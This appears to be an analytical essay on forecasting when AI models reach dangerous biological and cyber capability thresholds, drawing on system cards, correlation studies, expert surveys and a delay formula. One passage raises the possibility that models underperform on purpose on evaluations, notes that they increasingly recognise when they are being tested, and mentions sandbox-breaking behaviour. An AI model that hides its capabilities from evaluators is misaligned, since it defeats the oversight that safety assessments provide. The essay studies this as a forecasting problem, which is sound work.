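Which hazardous field came first depends on the capability level being compared. Biology and chemistry reached High with the launch described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, more than six months before cybersecurity did. Cybersecurity is the best documented of these fields, so it should have reached High first if scarce text were the main obstacle. But it was the first to reach Critical, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced about seven months after cybersecurity reached High. Biology and chemistry were still at High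 16 months after the ChatGPT agent launch, according to the assessment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### What a threshold date means

OpenAI's capability levels measure different kinds of ability in biology and cyber. A model is High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help with known threats, which may require only good advice. The cyber levels depend on what a model can automate. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved, or plan and run a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Models may have reached High in biology before cyber simply because advising is easier than acting.

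GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October 2026, also meets the Critical threshold. It is a cheap model for operating office software, and OpenAI gives the example of entering invoices into an accounting program. A general office assistant can evidently now have dangerous cyber skills, although training on code probably contributed to them.

Precaution makes the dates harder to compare. A company that can't rule out a danger will tolerate less doubt when the possible harm is greater. Anthropic says it concentrated on biology first partly because a biological attack could be unusually severe. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever the probability that a model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm it could do, exceeds a fixed amount. If the harm in biology is ten times the harm in cybersecurity, the company might act at a probability of 3% in biology and 30% in cybersecurity. It would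 then add safeguards for biology first even if models improved equally fast in both fields.

The decisions also depend on how a company counts refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers Rosalind, a version of Astra for approved biology laboratories. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Rosalind has the same parameters as Astra and no extra training, but it refuses fewer questions. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63.3% and Rosalind 78.3%, so refusals alone seem to have lowered Astra's score by 15 points.

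Astra scored 90.0% and Rosalind 85.0% when refusals were counted as correct, which suggests that this method inflates the scores of models that refuse often. Both models score below OpenAI's 80% mark before this adjustment and above it afterward. With the adjustment, Rosalind passes three of the four tests OpenAI uses as indications of High capability.

Anthropic's decisions rest even more on judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 as the ability to do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". It had also revised its threshold for new weapons earlier in the year, as its *Risk Report* (2026) shows. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees that the next model was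 also below CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company knows how high a score would have changed the decision.

The dates are also launch dates, and a company can hold a model back for months. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that new safety requirements are slowing its releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back. As developers become more careful, they will announce capabilities longer after models acquire them, and the lag between fields will be harder to infer from announcement dates.

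None of these dates marks a threshold for nuclear weapons alone, so the field in which governments withhold the most information cannot be compared with the others on timing. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards covered nuclear weapons, but the company says its evaluations at first focused mainly on biology. CB-1 and CB-2 cover chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. xAI said it had not evaluated nuclear capabilities.

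### Do hazardous scores follow general ones?

Test scores track progress in more detail than announcements do. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether models that are more capable in general also know more about hazardous subjects. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general tests, including mathematics, common sense and medical exams. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum captured about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used it as their measure of general capability.

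Next, they ranked the models by general capability and by WMDP score, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. The paper prints these with minus signs because it counts ignorance of hazardous subjects as safety. For the 21 models whose training computation the team could estimate, ranking by computation instead of general capability gave similar correlations, from 0.83 to 0.91.

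By this measure, WMDP scores correlate with general ability about as strongly as scores on ordinary tests do. The same method gives 0.78 for the GPQA science questions and 0.89 for a test of reading comprehension. There is also little sign that any one hazardous field departs from this pattern. Chemistry has the lowest correlation, but a difference of 0.07 means very little with only 26 models, many of them from the same few families.

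These correlations count against a strong form of the scarcity view, in which general ability rises but hazardous knowledge does not. They are weak evidence of how long the lag is. Suppose models A, B and C score 50, 70 and 90 on general tests and 10, 30 and 50 on tests of hazardous knowledge, and that 50 is expert level on both. Both kinds of test rank the models in the same order, so the correlation is 1. But A already reaches expert level on the general tests, while only C reaches it on the hazardous ones. If C came out three years after A, the lag is three years. If the hazardous scores had been 50, 70 and 90, the correlation would still be 1, but the lag would be zero.

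If the correlation between general and hazardous scores is high and stable, a forecaster can use a future model's general score to estimate its hazardous one. This would not change the length of a three-year lag, but it would make the lag easier to anticipate.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this correlation. The 26 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024, and correlations are usually high over such a wide range. Age, for example, predicts height much better among children aged two to sixteen than within one school class. Forecasters mostly care about the strongest models, and the correlation may be weaker among those alone. The general tests also include some medicine and biology, so they overlap a little with WMDP, which covers only published knowledge.

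Results from 2026 suggest that the relationship between general and dangerous capabilities may be looser among the best models. OpenAI's scores on unpublished laboratory protocols barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Scores on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability fell slightly with GPT-6.2, according to thezvi, although OpenAI called the new models its most capable for cybersecurity. Perhaps biological capability has started to lag, but flawed questions or more refusals could also explain these scores.

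A model may also do badly on purpose. thezvi raises this worry about GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's latest models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any of its other recent models, which the company says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Neither finding shows that a model has hidden its biological knowledge, but if one did, its scores would look the same as if scarce documentation had held it back.

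### Two forecasts that missed

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The institute summarises the survey in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Respondents predicted when a model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median respondent expected this after 2030, according to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

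The institute then worked with SecureBio to compare the teams with actual models. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the top-performing team. This happened within months of the survey, and most respondents' forecasts were off by more than five years. They had also said that most of the other capabilities in the study would probably arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks models had probably reached one of those as well, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

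There was some evidence before o3 that models could do well on this test. Bryce Cai reported in a talk, summarised in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai 2025), that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had matched the median virologist on it. Matching the median is much easier than beating the best team, but GPT-4o's score should have made a wait of five years or more look doubtful. The test was new, and many respondents may not have known how well existing models did on it. They may also have believed that troubleshooting depends on experience a model can't get from text. Ignorance of current scores would be far easier to correct than that belief, but the survey doesn't separate the two explanations.

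In the same survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the top team of virologists. A second survey by the institute began after o3 had matched that team, yet its median for 2028 was still 0.3%. It had different respondents and a slightly broader definition of the event, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, people seem not to have raised their estimates as the conditional forecasts implied they would.

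That second survey was about the laboratory trial in which novices with models did no better than novices without them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. This time, the forecasts were too high. The median respondent expected 27% of novices with models to complete the core tasks, and 5.2% did.

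The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Their medians were 40% with models and 30% without, compared with 16% and 8% for the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues warn that comparisons between such small groups are noisy. But the virologists, like the retired weapons scientists, may well have forgotten how hard it is to start.

After hearing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted the results of a repeat trial, and their median forecast for the group using models was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These are modest gains for five years of progress, but the respondents had just learned that their earlier forecasts were far too high and may have overcorrected.

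Participants in one survey underestimated what a model could answer, and participants in the other overestimated what a beginner could do with the answers. Different people took part in each, so the surveys don't show that anyone made both mistakes. But predicting when AI will enable biological weapons requires both judgments, so a forecaster could make both mistakes, and they could cancel out to give a plausible date for the wrong reasons.

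### From a slowdown to a delay in years

Filtering experiments offer another route to a forecast. They measure the delay from scarcity in computation, and a forecaster can convert that into time. The conversion uses effective compute, which is the amount of computation in a training run adjusted for improvements in algorithms that get more out of each unit. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, then after t years it has grown by g^t. A delay ends when that growth equals the compute slowdown S, so g^t = S, and therefore:

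delay in years = ln(S) / ln(g)

This example assumes that computation grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms contribute another factor of three, so g = 15. If algorithms contribute nothing on the subject in question, g = 5. The slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 come from Rathi and Radford's removal of medical text, and the slowdown of 1.18 (1 / 0.85) comes from Roland and colleagues' experiment with missing labels.

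| Text removed | Slowdown | Delay if g = 15 | Delay if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half of the specialised text | 1.18 | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Whole medical documents | 30 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Medical words and phrases wherever they occur | 7,000 | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |

The spread from three weeks to five and a half years is the most useful thing in the table. Nearly all of it comes from how much text is left, which nobody knows for most hazardous subjects. Because the formula takes the logarithm of the slowdown, even a large uncertainty in it changes the answer only moderately. Multiplying the slowdown by ten adds about ten months at the faster rate of growth and 17 months at the slower one.

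These figures illustrate a method and are not estimates of real lags. They come from small models and a measure of text prediction, and filtering leaves much less text on a topic than natural scarcity does.

The right value of g depends on the kind of knowledge. Newer models recall obscure facts barely better than older models of the same size, so better algorithms may contribute little in a subject made up mostly of such facts, and the right-hand column is closer to the truth there. The faster rate is more reasonable for a subject that depends on method.

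The formula also assumes that the delay is the same whether measured backward or forward. Rathi and Radford's slowdowns compare a filtered model with smaller unfiltered ones, so they measure how long ago an unfiltered model would have reached the filtered model's level. The filtered model may take longer than that to reach the unfiltered model's present level, since the gap widened as the models grew.

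If the slowdown grows tenfold with every hundredfold increase in computation, a model with an initial slowdown of 30 needs 900 times as much computation, because its slowdown will also have reached 900 by then. At g = 15, the wait is 2.5 years, instead of 1.3 if the slowdown stayed constant. With an initial slowdown of 7,000, it is 6.5 years instead of 3.3.

Growth won't stay constant either. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards, and may postpone it further, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. A delay this short hardly matters, but a long industry-wide slowdown would lengthen every delay in the table.

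AI could also speed up its own development. thezvi cites a METR estimate that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. If algorithmic progress sped up by the same factor, which is doubtful, a year would bring 1.9 years' worth of it. Then g would be 5 × 3^1.9, or about 40, and the 1.3-year delay would shrink to 11 months.

For facts that a model can neither read nor infer, the slowdown is infinite and the calculation has no answer.

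Even a perfectly accurate figure would measure how long scarce documentation delays competence, not how far competence lags behind the general milestone. If models would otherwise have mastered the subject a year before that milestone, a delay of 1.3 years would put them less than four months behind it.

### A forecasting procedure

A forecast needs an event that somebody can later check. "Reaches CB-2" is a poor choice because a company decides when that has happened and can revise the definition. A better choice specifies a task, a pass mark, a type of user and the tools available. An example is "trained biologists with a model and a search engine complete this harmless laboratory procedure within four weeks at least half the time".

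The forecaster then lists the steps of the task and asks of each whether ordinary literature covers it. Covered steps can follow the general trend, with no extra delay. For the others, the reason why the expertise is missing determines what could end the delay:

| Why the expertise is missing | What could supply it | How to forecast the step |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Larger models, search, more weight on journals | General trend plus a delay that shrinks over time |
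| Withheld | Inference from adjacent literature, leaks | A probability that inference succeeds, with a wide range of dates |
| Unwritten | Experts who write it down, practice with automatic checks, the user's own practice | Separate estimates for what people could put into words and what they can only practise |
| Removed by the developer | Search, further training on the missing text | A separate estimate for each developer, and little delay for users who can get the text |

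A forecaster who has only a general impression that a field is "secretive" will tend to assume the same delay for every step. That delay is likely to be too long for facts that rarely appear online and may be far too short for facts that are withheld.

The next job is to forecast the model and the user separately. Let p be the probability that a model is competent at the task by a given date. Let s₁ be the user's chance of success with a competent model, and s₀ the chance without one. Then:

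chance of success = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

With invented figures for two kinds of user:

| User | s₀ | s₁ | Chance of success if p = 0.2 | Chance of success if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 6% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Trained scientist | 10% | 30% | 14% | 26% |

A forecaster who estimated p at 0.2 when it was really 0.8 would barely misjudge the danger from novices, but would estimate the trained scientist's chance of success at about half its true value. Forecasters were surprised by o3 because they had made this kind of mistake about the model. The forecast that 27% of novices would succeed in the laboratory was wrong mainly because of its estimate of s₁.

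A good starting estimate for when models will become competent at a hazardous task is the date they reach expert level on ordinary tasks of the same kind, with no added lag. Virology troubleshooting supports this, because models outperformed most specialists at it while people were still forecasting a long wait. Forecasters should then move the date later only for the specific steps that scarce documentation affects, and should check current models' scores before predicting those of future models.

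How well models predict unpublished results should affect the estimates for withheld knowledge. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The correct answers come from 21 results that seven academics haven't yet shared publicly. Strong scores would suggest that a model can infer what it hasn't read. But if each result counted as one yes-or-no prediction, random guessing would get 15 or more right about 4% of the time, so the set is too small to detect a modest ability.

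Forecasters should treat a low score as evidence of a longer delay only after ruling out more mundane causes. Anthropic sells one model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Help Net Security explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a biology question, the older Opus 5 answers it instead. Someone testing Fable's knowledge of biology could unknowingly measure Opus 5 and mistake the difference between the two models for a delay in biology competence.

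Web search can distort comparisons too, though perhaps less than expected. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected Astra's score on SecureBio's test of obscure biology from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search in the original run and the models it was compared with had not. The 2.4-point gain suggests that search supplied little that Astra lacked on those questions. If a later model gained 20 points from search, that would be a reason to shorten the estimated delay for rare facts.

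Laboratory trials deserve the most weight in estimating the user's chance of success. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. The respondents' median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A trial result like that would be a strong reason to raise s₁ for novices. One more success or failure in a group of 77 changes the rate by only 1.3 percentage points, which is too little to be a strong reason for changing s₁.

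Trained users need to be tested separately. Anthropic gave expert teams 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 for research tasks on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and on rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the company's previous model, according to the passages of the system card that thezvi quotes. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new an idea was. The time saved is also an estimate, not a comparison with teams that worked without a model. This is good evidence that experts work faster with the model and a reason to raise s₁ for them, but only a little because the feasibility scores were low.

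If models begin to do the physical work through automated laboratories, the user's skill will matter less and the forecast will depend more on p. Turner describes an early test by Sequitur Research that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, using harmless organisms, GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. Success in a simulation should change the estimate only slightly, but success with real equipment, over several steps and without a scientist stepping in to help, should change it a lot.

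Reports of misuse help estimate a different number, the count of people who try. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is a reason to give trained users more weight in a forecast. It would be evidence about s₁ only if investigators established how far the scientists had got and how much of that progress was due to the model.
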